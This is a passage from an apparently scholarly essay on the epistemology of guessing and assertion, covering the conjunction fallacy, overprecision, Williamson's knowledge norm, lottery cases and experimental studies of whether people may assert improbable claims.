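One box separated the two models. It held five balls of one color, three each of two others and one of the fourth. Based on the trade-off formula, Quillien and his colleagues expected most people to name two colors, but people mostly named one or three. This fits the compression model, because naming two colors would suggest that the second was more common than the third. Dorst and Mandelkern's extra hypothesis also explains the result, since people who want their guess to stand out will avoid separating two equally common colors. The result fits Skipper's formula too, as naming two colors is never the best guess under it. Naming two beats naming three only when J is above about 2.19, but naming one already beats naming two when J is above 1.97. The result therefore counts against the original formula without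 the extra hypothesis, but less clearly against the idea of a trade-off.

### Does the trade-off explain the conjunction fallacy?

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and it is among the best-known evidence that people reason badly about probability.

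Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people rank the two statements by how good they are as guesses. Suppose the question is whether Linda is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist, which gives four complete answers. "Bank teller" excludes two of them and "feminist bank teller" excludes three, so the longer statement gains a factor of J^(1/4). If the chance that she is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller, is 0.8, the longer statement is 80% as probable as the shorter one. It is then the better guess when 0.8 × J^(1/4) is above 1, which requires J to be above about 2.44, well below the 10.25 needed for "Yale".

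The formula implies that the mistake should become more common as the added claim becomes more likely. Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi tested this in 2012 by describing a man named Mark, who held anywhere from 0 to all 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets he held, the more often people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". People also make the mistake when the two parts of the statement are unrelated. In a 1986 study by Frank Yates and Bruce Carlson, 56% of people made it with a statement that combined a governor's success in raising a state tax with an actress's winning an Academy Award. These results are hard to explain with Tversky and Kahneman's own theory that people judge how well a description matches a stereotype.

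But the explanation requires people to rank guesses that nobody should make. "A feminist who is not a bank teller" would be a far better guess about Linda than either option, but the experimenters did not offer it. Linnemann and Azhar propose an explanation that does not use J. The participants had no exact probabilities, so their estimates were probably rough. If the two statements seem about equally probable, the more specific one looks at least as good on probability and better on informativeness. This explanation works well when the added claim is very likely, but it is less convincing when the difference in probability is too large to overlook.

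Tversky and Kahneman had asked people about probability, so they thought it unlikely that people were ranking the statements by how informative they were. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that in everyday speech, "What's most likely?" is often just a request for a guess. They repeat Michael Lewis's story that when Kahneman told his students they had violated a rule of logic, one of them shouted back that he had only asked for her opinion.

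In several experiments, some people chose to bet on the conjunction, which misunderstanding the question can't explain. If a bet pays $10 when a statement is true, "bank teller" pays whenever "feminist bank teller" does, and the extra detail earns nothing. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that these bets are a mistake. They think people apply a useful habit where it doesn't help, and find it hard to separate how probable a claim is from how good it is as an answer. But a person who can't separate the two when money is at stake is still reasoning badly, even if her unconscious estimates of probability are accurate.

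Other results don't clearly favor either side. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how probable it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and gave higher numbers on average. Dorst and Mandelkern count this in their favor because the second claim is more informative. But both groups were estimating probabilities rather than choosing between answers, and the mention of an earthquake may have helped people imagine how such a flood could happen. People also make the mistake less often when they estimate how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. The trade-off theory explains this because any number is a complete answer to "how many?", so neither answer is more informative. The reason may instead be that counting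 makes it obvious that one group contains the other.

### Intervals that are too narrow

People make a similar trade when they estimate quantities. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) that people often prefer a narrow interval that misses the true value to a wide one that contains it. Suppose a museum opened in 1912. One person says it opened between 1905 and 1911, and another says between 1800 and 1950. Only the second answer is right, but the first seems more useful.

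This preference supports the idea that people value informativeness, but it conflicts with Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, which gives every false answer a value of 0 and every true one a value of at least 1. They set aside whether some false guesses are closer to the truth than others. That hardly matters for guesses about law schools, but when people guess a date, an error of one year is better than an error of a century. A theory of numerical estimates should therefore include some credit for closeness, and a close but false answer must then be able to score higher than a true but very vague one.

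The same preference may explain some of what psychologists call overprecision. When people are asked for intervals that they are, say, 90% sure contain the right answer, their intervals are usually too narrow and miss it much more than 10% of the time. The standard explanation is overconfidence. In an essay on this finding, Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people may instead be choosing intervals that balance accuracy against informativeness. In Latif's case, if someone asks for a list of schools that you are at least 90% sure includes his choice, you have to name all four, because the three likeliest have a combined probability of only 0.88. If you instead gave your best guess with J = 5, you would name Yale and Harvard and be right only 68% of the time, so you would look overconfident even though your credences matched the evidence exactly.

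Defenders of the standard view can answer that the instructions specified 90%, and that your list will mislead anyone who relies on it, whatever the reason it is short. They can also point out that the two explanations predict different answers if researchers ask people, after they have given their intervals, how likely each interval is to contain the true value. Someone who was only trying to be informative should say about 68% in the Latif case. If she says 90%, she is overconfident in a way that her wish to be informative doesn't explain.

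## Must you know what you assert?

You can reasonably guess that Latif will go to Yale while thinking it more likely that he won't. But if you tell his landlord in New Haven, "Latif is going to Yale," the landlord will probably assume you have heard something definite, and he may turn away other tenants. If he then learns you were guessing from where earlier applicants went, he has reason to complain. On the most widely discussed account of assertion, your mistake was to say something you did not know.

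### Williamson's rule

The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed this account in *Knowing and asserting* (1996). His rule is

One must: assert p only if one knows p.

You know something only if it is true and you believe it on good grounds, and even that may not be enough. Smith (2022), in *Two accounts of assertion*, repeats an example in which you see a dog disguised as a sheep and conclude that there is a sheep in the meadow. By luck there is one, out of sight behind a hill. Your belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge, so the rule forbids you to assert it.

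The rule prohibits asserting something you don't know. You can comply by finding out first or by keeping quiet, and you don't have to say everything you know. If you have only the records, you may tell the landlord that Latif will go to one of the four schools, or that 38% of applicants with his offers chose Yale. You may not tell him that Latif won't go to NYU, even though your credence in that is 0.88. If a friend who knows that Latif has turned down NYU tells you so, you probably know it too and may pass it on.

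Williamson calls the rule constitutive of assertion, by analogy with the rules of a game. The rules of chess make it the game it is, and on his view a speech act is an assertion because this rule applies to it. People can still break the rule, just as basketball players who break the rule against contact are still playing basketball. Someone who asserts what she doesn't know makes an assertion without the authority to do so, like someone who gives an order without being in command. Williamson did not think it obvious that assertion has such a rule, but he proposed assuming that it does to see what this would explain.

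Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, asks instead which rule people enforce by criticizing those who break it and trusting those who follow it. That rule could differ from Williamson's, just as referees may tolerate contact that the rulebook forbids. Philosophers defend Williamson's rule mainly with evidence about how people talk, whereas Graham relies on experiments about which assertions people consider permissible.

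### Three arguments from ordinary speech

Suppose a large lottery has been drawn but nobody has announced the result. If you tell Bruce, who holds one ticket, "Your ticket has lost", he will assume you have inside information. When he finds out you were relying on the odds, he may think you should have kept quiet. Keith DeRose, in *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996), finds that this holds even with 20 million tickets. You may say that the ticket is "probably a loser", or even that it is "quite certain" to be one, but not simply that it is a loser. Many philosophers also think you don't know that it is a loser, and Williamson's knowledge rule would explain why you can't say so. By itself, the case shows only that a very high probability is not enough for assertion. To reach the knowledge rule, we must also accept that your ignorance is what makes the assertion improper.

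The second argument is about a sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore found absurd, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." The sentence can be true, because it often rains without your knowing it, but you could never know that it is true. To know it, you would have to know both that it is raining and that you don't know it is raining. Since whatever you know is true, you would then both know and not know that it is raining. Under the rule, therefore, you must never assert the sentence, which would explain why it sounds wrong.

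Graham thinks this shows at most that a speaker represents herself as knowing what she asserts, not that she breaks a rule if she doesn't know it. When you walk into a shop, you represent yourself as interested in buying something, but no rule requires you to be. Graham also describes Peter van Elswyk's proposal that a plain sentence contains an unspoken "I know", in the same position as the "I think" in "It's raining, I think". Moore's sentence would then clash with itself because of what it means, whether or not assertion has a norm. Graham says defenders of the knowledge rule have to rule out such alternatives, but doesn't claim that van Elswyk is right.

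The third argument comes from how people respond to assertions. If you say that Latif is going to Yale, the landlord can ask, "How do you know?" You can't reply that you never claimed to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that Williamson also points to the more aggressive "Do you know that?" and the dismissive "You don't know that!" If knowledge gives a speaker the authority to assert, these replies question or deny that authority with increasing force. Similarly, if the landlord asks whether Latif is going to Yale, a normal way to decline to answer is to say "I don't know", even though he asked about Latif and not about you.

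This would show that hearers hold an asserter to a standard that she fails if she admits she doesn't know. But "How do you know?" may just be a request for reasons. Graham notes that once a speaker has given excellent reasons, nobody goes on to say, "Yes, I see that, but how do you know?"

### Could the norm be a threshold of probability?

A Lockean can't replace the knowledge requirement with a credence threshold below 1 because, as with belief, the probability that a ticket has lost exceeds any such threshold in a large enough lottery. In DeRose's lottery that probability is 0.99999995, so the threshold would have to be at least that high to forbid asserting that the ticket has lost.

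A threshold that high would also forbid most of what people properly say. If you read in the newspaper that a band is playing tonight, and newspaper listings are right 99.9% of the time, you can tell a friend that the band is playing. Yet your credence in this is lower than your credence that Bruce's ticket has lost, so any threshold that permits the first assertion also permits the second. You could set a separate threshold for lottery tickets, but you would need a reason other than wanting to get this case right.

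Moore's sentence causes similar trouble for a rule that lets you assert whatever is 99.9% likely. In the lottery, you can be certain that you don't know whether Bruce's ticket has lost, so your credence in "It has lost, but I don't know that it has" is as high as your credence that it has lost. The rule would therefore let you assert that sentence too.

A threshold of exactly 1 deals with the lottery, but its effect on the newspaper case depends on what the number measures. If it measures how much you would bet, hardly anyone reaches 1 for a newspaper listing. Williamson instead uses the probability of a claim given all of a person's evidence. *Certainty and Assertion* (Vollet, 2020) reports that, for Williamson, whatever you know has a probability of 1 in this sense. If you know that the band is playing, you meet the threshold, but in the lottery case the ticket's chance of winning keeps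 you below it. This sorts the cases correctly, but only because we have already decided what you know, so a Lockean can't use it to replace knowledge with probability.

You could instead ask which threshold for assertion would do a community the most good. In *Norms of Assertion and Communication in Social Networks*, Olsson and Vallinder (2013) simulated groups of 2 to 20 people trying to find out whether a claim is true. At each step, a person could investigate for herself, with about a 60% chance of getting the right answer, or, if her credence had reached the threshold, tell her contacts what she thought. They scored each threshold by how much it raised the group's average credence in the truth. The best threshold was about 0.92 after 10 steps and around 0.99 after 100, and it approached 1 as the number of steps grew.

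They offer a tentative explanation. With a high threshold, people hear less from others and rely more on their own investigations, which check the facts more directly. When people have little time to investigate, they do better to listen to one another, despite the greater risk of error. This seems a good reason for people in a hurry to speak before they are certain. But it doesn't explain the lottery case, because a threshold of 0.92 would let you tell Bruce that his ticket has lost in a lottery with only 13 tickets. The simulation also treats two people with equal credences alike, even if one has a witness and the other only a statistic.

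### Weaker norms

Matthew Weiner thinks you need only say what is true. His best cases are predictions. A naval captain with long experience of fighting the French watches their ships manoeuvre and tells his lieutenant what they will do next. This seems proper if he turns out to be right, although he can hardly know that he is. Weiner uses Grice's ideas about conversation to explain the lottery case. If you tell Bruce that his ticket has lost, he will presumably think you have information beyond the odds, which he already knows. You therefore mislead him even if the ticket has lost.

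The truth rule needs this extra help because the demand for evidence that it supports is already met in the lottery case. A speaker who wants to say only true things should have evidence for them, but the odds are excellent evidence that Bruce's ticket has lost. In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, Benton denies that cases like the captain's refute the knowledge rule, and he and John Turri later argued that predicting is a separate speech act with its own norm. But then the knowledge rule might not apply to "Latif will go to Yale", which is also a prediction. It would still apply to "Latif has chosen Yale" if he has decided and you haven't heard, even though your evidence would be the same.

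Igor Douven's norm is that speakers should assert only what is rationally credible to them, which need not be true. He argues that this norm is simpler than Williamson's and explains most of the evidence from conversation equally well. To rule out asserting that a lottery ticket will lose, he appeals to the lottery paradox and to closure for credible claims. But if each claim in the historian's book is credible, closure would also let her assert that the whole book is correct.

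Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that a speaker need not even believe what she says, provided it is reasonable for her to believe it. In her best-known example, Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout Christian, has believed in creationism since childhood. She recognizes that the scientific evidence strongly supports evolution, but her faith keeps her from believing in it. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. She doesn't know this, because knowledge requires belief, yet she seems to have done her job well.

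Some reply that Stella presents what science has found without asserting it herself. But her pupils will take her word for it and could fairly ask how she knows, so what she says looks very much like an assertion. Others reply that she breaks the rule of assertion but does right overall, because a teacher has a duty to teach good science. The critic will answer that nothing seems wrong with what she told the class, even before we consider her duties. Christopher Willard-Kyle changes the norm slightly, so that a speaker need only be in a position to know what she asserts. Stella meets this condition, since she has the evidence and lacks only the belief. The change seems to accommodate her while still requiring assertions to be true, but it abandons the claim that the speaker must know what she asserts.

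### Justified belief

Jonathan Kvanvig, who rejects Williamson's knowledge rule in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, holds that assertion requires justified belief. Smith, whose normality account of belief treats a witness as better evidence than a statistic, defends the same norm. He argues that it explains all three kinds of evidence for the knowledge rule.

Smith replies that the odds don't justify believing that Bruce's ticket has lost. He thinks you can't aim at justified belief without also aiming at knowledge, even though you may end up with a justified belief that isn't knowledge. When you mistake the dog for a sheep, something you are unaware of prevents you from knowing. In the lottery, you can see in advance that the odds won't give you knowledge. If they still justified the belief, you could deliberately settle for a justified belief that falls short of knowledge, and Smith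 finds this a completely alien picture of how people form beliefs.

To explain Moore's sentence, Smith imagines that you are in a shop and believe a couch is red because it looks red. If you learn that a red light is shining on it, you should give up the belief. You should also give it up if you learn only that you don't know the couch is red, because then something must be wrong with the lighting, your eyes or some other part of your evidence. So you can't justifiably believe both that the couch is red and that you don't know it is. This also explains why "You don't know that" works as a challenge. It applies whatever your evidence is, whereas "There's a red light on it" gives you no reason to back down if you read the color in a catalogue.

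If Smith is right about what justifies a belief, then the three arguments don't favor knowledge over justified belief. A Lockean can't use his defence, since she thinks the odds justify believing that a ticket will lose. Knowledge still has some part in Smith's explanation, because a belief loses its justification when you learn that it isn't knowledge. But he is unsure whether this gives knowledge a special status, since justified belief could be the main goal.

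Williamson mainly objects that such norms miss what is wrong with a false assertion. If you reasonably but wrongly say that there is snow outside, he thinks the assertion itself is faulty, whether or not you are at fault. Smith can reply that the assertion failed in its aim but broke no rule. Rosenkranz (2021), in *Problems for factive accounts of assertion*, goes further, arguing that rules requiring truth or knowledge lead to a contradiction. Suppose Ann tells you that Latif is going to Yale without knowing that he is, but she does know that she is telling you this.

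- If you may assert only what you know, Ann ought not to say that Latif is going to Yale.
- If you may assert what you know, she may say, "I am telling you that Latif is going to Yale."
- What she may do must be compatible with everything she ought to do.

But if Ann did as she ought and said nothing about Yale, her report about herself would be false, so she couldn't know it. So she is permitted to say something she could not know if she met her other obligation. Williamson can avoid the contradiction by judging each assertion separately, so that her report is permissible even though her claim about Yale is not. Rosenkranz thinks this version still has unacceptable results. The argument seems to damage a particular statement of the knowledge rule more than it damages the idea that people should say only what they know.

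### Certainty

Jason Stanley argues that knowledge is too weak a requirement. "It is raining, but it is not certain that it is" sounds about as bad as Moore's sentence, and the knowledge rule doesn't explain this if you can know something without being certain of it. Vollet develops a similar view, in which the required certainty depends on the speaker's evidence, not just her conviction. A man whose guru's book convinces him that he is a cabbage may feel certain of it, but he shouldn't assert it.

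The obvious objection is that people can seldom be certain. Vollet replies that what counts as certain depends on the context, as what counts as tall does. A passenger who has just landed can say on the phone that it is certain he is on the ground, because he can see it through the window. But a student in a class on Descartes can deny that it is certain there is a table in the room, though she sees it just as clearly. Duncan Pritchard objects that people who know where they parked their car readily concede, when asked, that they aren't certain. Vollet thinks a more natural answer is "Yes, I'm fairly certain", which stands by the assertion.

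That answer fits badly with DeRose's lottery example. DeRose thinks you can say it is "quite certain" that a ticket is a loser, but you can't simply say that it is a loser. If being fairly certain is enough to assert where the car is, Vollet needs to explain why being quite certain isn't enough to assert that the ticket lost. Turri also objects that "Do you know whether Latif is going to Yale?" is an ordinary way to ask where he is going, but "Are you certain that he is going to Yale?" is an odd way to start the conversation. This suggests that people who want information normally ask what someone knows, and ask about certainty only when they have some reason to check.

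### Breaking a rule without blame

Most critics find the knowledge rule too strong because people who make honest mistakes on good evidence break it. Williamson's defenders reply that such speakers do break the rule but have an excuse. If you promise to collect a friend from the airport and your car breaks down on the way, you have broken your promise, though nobody should blame you. Similarly, a speaker who had every reason to think she knew something may have broken the rule by asserting it but still acted reasonably.

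People sometimes confuse having an excuse with following a rule. Turri and Peter Blouw described a driver who is doing 65 miles an hour in a 55 zone, but whose speedometer shows 55 because of a mechanic's mistake. Almost all participants said that she should not be criticized, and about half denied that she was doing anything incorrect. When participants were given the option of saying that she broke the rule unintentionally, more than 90% chose it. If people judge assertions the same way, they may call a false assertion permissible when they mean only that the speaker is not to blame.

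Critics think this defence explains too much, because it works just as well for stricter rules. Vollet uses it to defend a certainty rule. If someone properly says where her car is without being certain, he can say that she broke the rule blamelessly. Peter Pagin worries that this lets philosophers discard any intuition that doesn't fit their preferred norm. The defence is reasonable for Doreen because we already know the speed limit. For assertion, the rule is in dispute, so we need a way to tell an excuse from permission. One way is to give people both options and see which they choose.

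### The experiments

In 2013 Turri told participants about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Half the participants read that the inventory was right and half that it was wrong. When it was wrong, more than 80% said that Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch. When it was right, only 3% said so. Her evidence was the same in both versions, so Turri concluded that people accept a factive norm, meaning one that requires assertions to be true. He concluded from later experiments that the norm requires knowledge.

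Other researchers repeated the experiment with different questions. The table shows the results Graham reports for the version in which the inventory is wrong.

| Study | Question or statement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Turri (2013) | Should Maria tell her guest that she has the watch? | Over 80% no |
| Reuter and Brössel (2019) | Same question | 69% no, 19% yes |
| Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) | Same question | 89% no |
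| Reuter and Brössel (2019) | Is Maria permitted to tell her guest, asked once she has answered | 77% yes, 14% no |
| Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) | Maria should have told her guest | 82% agree |
| Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) | Maria should not have told her guest | 73% disagree |

One reason for the reversal is that "should" can refer either to what a rule requires or to what would help someone achieve her aim. Participants know that the inventory is wrong, but Maria doesn't. If they are asked what she should say when she hasn't answered yet, they can use what they know to advise her. She wants to tell the truth, so they advise her not to say that she has the watch. Once she has spoken, it is too late for advice, and participants are more likely to judge whether she acted properly on the evidence she had.

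Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann checked this with the 180 of their 202 participants who had said that Maria should not tell her guest. Half of them could choose any of three reasons, and 91% chose that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, while only 10% chose that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half had to say whether she would only fail in her intention or would also violate a rule, and 64% said she would only fail. This undermines Turri's interpretation of his result, though 35% said she would also violate a rule.

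Marsili and Wiegmann also tested whether participants thought Maria had broken a rule but had an excuse. In the versions that asked about what Maria had already said, 155 of 200 participants sided with her. These 155 were then asked whether she had broken the rules of conversation inadvertently or, given her excellent reasons, had not broken them. About 90% said that she had not broken them, which is very different from the answers about Doreen.

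In a further version that avoided talk of rules, 76% said it was permissible for Maria to answer as she did, and 24% said that she shouldn't have. Of those who called it permissible, 26% (about 20% of all participants) then said that she was responsible for telling the truth but had an excuse. Even if we add everyone who said she shouldn't have answered as she did, at most 44% gave responses that fit a factive norm. The true share is probably closer to a quarter, since 84% of those who said she shouldn't have explained this by her aims. A factive norm may therefore describe how some people judge assertions, but it doesn't seem to describe how most people do.

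In one of Markus Kneer's 2018 experiments, Julie says that there is yoghurt in her fridge. Depending on the version, she knows this, is right by luck, or is wrong and has no good reason to believe it. Participants rated separately whether she could say it and whether anyone could reproach her for it. Kneer and Marsili report that judgments of whether she could say it varied with whether she seemed to have good reasons, not with whether she seemed open to reproach. If people had called assertions permissible only because the speaker was blameless, the reproach ratings should have explained the differences.

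Kneer also found that people reject claims that are true but unjustified, and in 2021 he found the same pattern among speakers in the United States, Germany and Japan.

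## Can an improbable claim be properly asserted?

Maria based her false claim on excellent evidence, an inventory that she knew to be extremely accurate. The answers of the people who defended her therefore don't settle whether you may assert something on weak evidence, or even something that is probably false, such as "Latif is going to Yale". Most philosophers who write about assertion think you may not, including some who think you may believe it.

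John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre helped convince Dorst that people count as believing things on quite modest evidence, but they argue that assertion requires more. Suppose Miriam holds one ticket in a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets. You can sensibly say, "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know that she will." If you leave out "I think", the sentence sounds wrong. The simplest explanation is that assertion requires knowledge and belief doesn't, so your evidence can entitle you to believe that Miriam will lose without entitling you to say so.

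Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) reject this explanation in *Assertion is Weak*. In their view, evidence that entitles you to believe a claim also entitles you to assert it, and you can be entitled to do both even when the claim's probability is below one half.

### Takeout, a lottery and a guest list

They begin with things people ordinarily say. John is bringing takeout to dinner, and Liam thinks it 55% likely that he will bring Indian food, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When a friend asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." In a lottery with 2,000 tickets, Claire has bought 500 and 1,500 of her coworkers have bought one each. When someone asks Jill who she thinks will win, she says, "It'll be Claire." In a third case, 98 people have accepted invitations to a gala. Each has a 99% chance of coming, independently of the others, so the chance that all will come is 0.99^98,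 or about 37%. Yet if you ask the organizer how many guests there will be, "ninety-eight" seems a perfectly good answer.

| Claim | Probability | Next most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| John will bring Indian | 0.55 | Chinese, 0.25 |
| Claire will win | 0.25 | any one coworker, 0.0005 |
| 98 guests will come | 0.373 | 97 guests, 0.370 |
| Latif will go to Yale | 0.38 | Harvard, 0.30 |

Liam's answer is the most convincing of these. It would be much stranger for him to say that John will bring Chinese. Mandelkern and Dorst expect some readers to accept what Liam says but not what Jill says, and their formula for guesses offers an explanation. "Indian" is the best guess when J, the value placed on informativeness, is above about 4.5. J must be above about 10 for "Yale" and above about 20 for "Claire".

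The guest list is weaker evidence. If each guest had a 2% chance of staying away, there would be only a 14% chance that all 98 came, and 95, 96 and 97 would each be more likely than 98. The organizer would presumably still say "ninety-eight". That suggests she is reporting the number of acceptances, which she knows, rather than her best guess about attendance.

These claims are all about the future, so Benton and Turri could treat them as predictions. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that people talk about the past in the same way. After the polls close but before anyone has counted the votes, two friends can argue about who won with as little hedging as they used the day before to argue about who would win. It is also unclear how to separate predictions and guesses from assertions without relying on the norm in dispute. Defining assertions as statements that require strong evidence would not show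 how people should talk.

When Miriam says she has entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement, her friend Lucy tells her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" Miriam can object, "You don't know that!" Mandelkern and Dorst don't think this shows that Lucy spoke improperly, because you can raise remote possibilities against almost any assertion. Someone who tells you where her car is can't rule out that a thief has taken it. Still, Lucy's remark sounds better than telling Bruce that his ticket "has lost", even when Bruce's chance of winning is far smaller than Miriam's. Probability can't explain this difference. A better explanation is that Bruce will assume you have inside information, while Miriam knows that there is no result to see yet.

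### Asking for opinions and reporting them

If you want Marta to tell you about an election, you will probably ask, "What do you think will happen?" She can reply, "Joe will win." This exchange is puzzling on a strong view of assertion, which requires more than thinking a claim is true, because you invited an assertion by asking only what she thinks. If you asked what she is certain of, she might tell you only that the election will take place.

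Mandelkern and Dorst give two reasons to doubt that "Joe will win" is short for "I think Joe will win", which would mean Marta has described only her own opinion. First, she could add "but I don't know" to the longer sentence but not to the shorter one. Second, if you asked her what Mark thinks will happen and she answered "Joe will win", she would be making her own claim about the election, not reporting Mark's opinion.

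People also report assertions as beliefs. If Liam tells Mark on the phone that John will bring Indian food, Mark can tell the other guests that Liam thinks so. It would be strange to tell them, on this evidence alone, that Liam is certain. Similarly, you can respond to Liam with "Are you sure?" or "Do you know that?", but "Do you think that?" sounds hostile. Mandelkern and Dorst take this to show that speakers must believe what they say but can be more or less sure of it, so asking whether they believe it is close to an accusation.

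### "But I'm not completely certain"

Stanley noticed that following a claim with an admission that you aren't certain sounds about as bad as admitting that you don't know, as in "John will bring Indian, but I'm not completely confident that he will" or "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life on it." If these sentences are bad because the speaker admits to breaking the rule of assertion, the rule must require complete confidence, and even a willingness to bet your life. A grocery clerk could then never properly tell you which aisle the squash is in. Defenders of the knowledge rule could look for a different explanation of these sentences, but it would probably also explain why adding "but I don't know" sounds bad, and they would lose one of their main arguments.

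Mandelkern and Dorst doubt that it would be enough for Vollet to reply that ordinary contexts demand less certainty than this. Whether you would bet your life on a claim doesn't depend on the context. A speaker can also stand by what she said about where her car is while admitting that she isn't absolutely certain, but not while admitting that she doesn't believe it. Vollet might say that the speaker was certain enough until a question about certainty raised the standard. But suppose Catherine says she is sure that John will bring Indian food, and Ezra asks whether she is certain. If his question raised the standard, she could comfortably say no. In fact, she would seem to be taking back what she said.

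Quiz shows provide another argument. A host asks when the Seven Years' War started, and you say you know only that it was in the 1700s. He tells you to guess, and you say, "The war started in 1760." It actually started in 1756, but on Mandelkern and Dorst's view you have said nothing improper. If he asks whether you know that, you may also say that you don't. But you may not say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." Since you may say each half separately, the problem with the whole can't be that you asserted something you didn't know.

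Mandelkern and Dorst suggest instead that a speaker must act absolutely certain of a claim while asserting it, which they call Epistemic Posturing. The pretence lasts only as long as the assertion, so she can add in a new sentence that she doesn't know if 1760 is right but it's her best guess. Orders seem to work in the same way. It sounds wrong to say, "Close the door! I don't know if you will", although people may give orders without knowing that anyone will obey, as when a kidnapping victim shouts "Let me go!" Mandelkern and Dorst concede that they don't know why assertion should have such a rule, and that for now it only summarizes the examples. The knowledge rule has an advantage here because it explains why admitting ignorance should conflict with making a claim.

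### Saying the strongest thing you believe

They propose that you should say the strongest thing you believe about the question under discussion. Since they accept Holguín's account of belief, this in effect means stating your best guess. If a friend asks where Latif will go and your J is 5, you should say "Yale or Harvard". You also believe that he won't go to NYU, but that claim is weaker and would tell your friend less. If your J is 12, you should say "Yale", even though the probability that he goes there is only 38%.

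Your credence doesn't determine what you may say. Two people can have the same credence that Miriam will lose, even though one thinks she will and the other has no opinion. Mandelkern and Dorst find it natural for the first to say that Miriam will lose and very odd for the second to say so.

They hold that the balance between accuracy and informativeness varies with the conversation, and that the people talking can negotiate it. Witnesses under oath should not say whatever they think, but a shopper who asks a clerk for directions just wants a helpful suggestion. This would explain why saying "Yale" is acceptable at a dinner table but improper when talking to Latif's landlord.

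But sometimes "I think" is acceptable in the same conversation in which the plain claim isn't. Suppose someone who urgently needs to deposit a check asks you whether the bank is open. If you aren't sure, you may say "I think it's open", but you shouldn't say "It's open". Mandelkern and Dorst reply that she needs to find out whether you know. She can infer from "I think" that you don't, whereas the plain claim leaves it possible that you do. That is plausible, but it means you can say the strongest thing you believe and still mislead someone about your evidence. So their norm needs a further rule about what the listener will assume.

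### In defense of strong assertion

Peter van Elswyk and Matthew Benton think listeners make this assumption because assertion is strong. They distinguish signalling that you know something from being required to know it. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk describes this signal as the default for plain declarative sentences. The signal is enough to explain why "It's open" misleads the customer. If there is also a norm requiring you to know what you assert, it explains why she can criticize you for saying so.

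Van Elswyk and Benton don't agree that the quiz show contestant can properly say "The war started in 1760". The people they consulted preferred "My guess is that the war started in 1760", as you would expect if the plain sentence signals knowledge that the contestant has just denied having. They also think that a claim clashes with an admission of ignorance in the next sentence, which Mandelkern and Dorst deny. It would help to ask many more people how such sentences sound, because both sides rely mainly on those judgments and these sentences would decide between them.

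Van Elswyk and Benton also think that some weak assertions are excused violations, and they compare the norm to waiting your turn. Passengers let elderly people board a plane first, but shoppers are less forgiving of queue-jumping when a store has little stock. The dinner guests may excuse Liam because little depends on his answer. Van Elswyk and Benton admit that this makes the norm harder to refute with examples, and they want experiments to play a larger part. The experiments about Maria don't support this view, since most participants who defended her denied that she had broken any rule. Liam also doesn't seem to need an excuse, whereas people who jump a queue for a good reason usually explain themselves.

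Their account of guessing contexts fits him better. A teacher who urges her pupils to offer half-formed ideas can't complain that they don't know the answers, because she has lowered the standard to get them talking. The quiz host also lowers the standard when he tells you to guess. In a variant of the takeout case, Liam first says that he doesn't know what John will bring. Mark asks what he thinks, and Liam says, "He'll get Indian." It would be absurd for Mark to ask, "How do you know?" Mandelkern and Dorst conclude from this that assertion doesn't require knowledge. Van Elswyk and Benton say that the question is out of place because both men already know that Liam doesn't know.

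Van Elswyk and Benton also answer the arguments from opinions and reports. When you ask Marta what she thinks, she may give you a stronger answer than you requested. Similarly, some languages mark a speaker's source of evidence, and a German speaker can answer a question containing such a marker with a claim based on better evidence. This explanation works if Marta knows who will win. If she doesn't, her answer isn't stronger than you requested, and van Elswyk and Benton have to appeal again to lowered expectations. As for reports, journalists often write that an expert "thinks" something without implying that she doesn't know it. So that Mark can report what Liam thinks doesn't show that Liam conveyed only a belief. But this doesn't explain why Mark can't also report that Liam is sure, at least if assertion requires certainty.

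Their most serious objection is that a weak norm doesn't keep assertions reliable, because acting as if you are certain doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. Mandelkern and Dorst also require belief, but they set no minimum probability for it. If you know only that Jill has said the strongest thing she believes, you can conclude that nobody is more likely to win than Claire, but not whether Claire's chance is 25% or 99%. You could ask Jill if she is sure. But Mandelkern and Dorst also find it natural for Mark, after his call to Liam, to tell the others simply that John will bring Indian food. The guests then hear a 55% guess as a plain fact, from someone who may not know how confident Liam was.

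The strong view has trouble explaining the sentences about certainty. If a speaker signals only that she knows something, it isn't clear why she can't add that she wouldn't bet her life on it. If she signals absolute certainty, Liam's answer becomes even harder to defend. The weak view doesn't explain why speakers must act as if they are certain, or why a listener like the bank customer assumes that someone who makes a plain claim knows it to be true.

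The cases support a narrower conclusion than the claim that assertion is weak. It seems proper to assert an improbable claim when your listeners can tell that it is your best guess, but not when they will take it as new information. Liam, Jill and the quiz contestant are talking to people who already know that nobody has the answer. Latif's landlord doesn't know this when you say "Yale", and neither does Bruce when you tell him that his ticket has lost.

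### Conclusions that scientists do not believe

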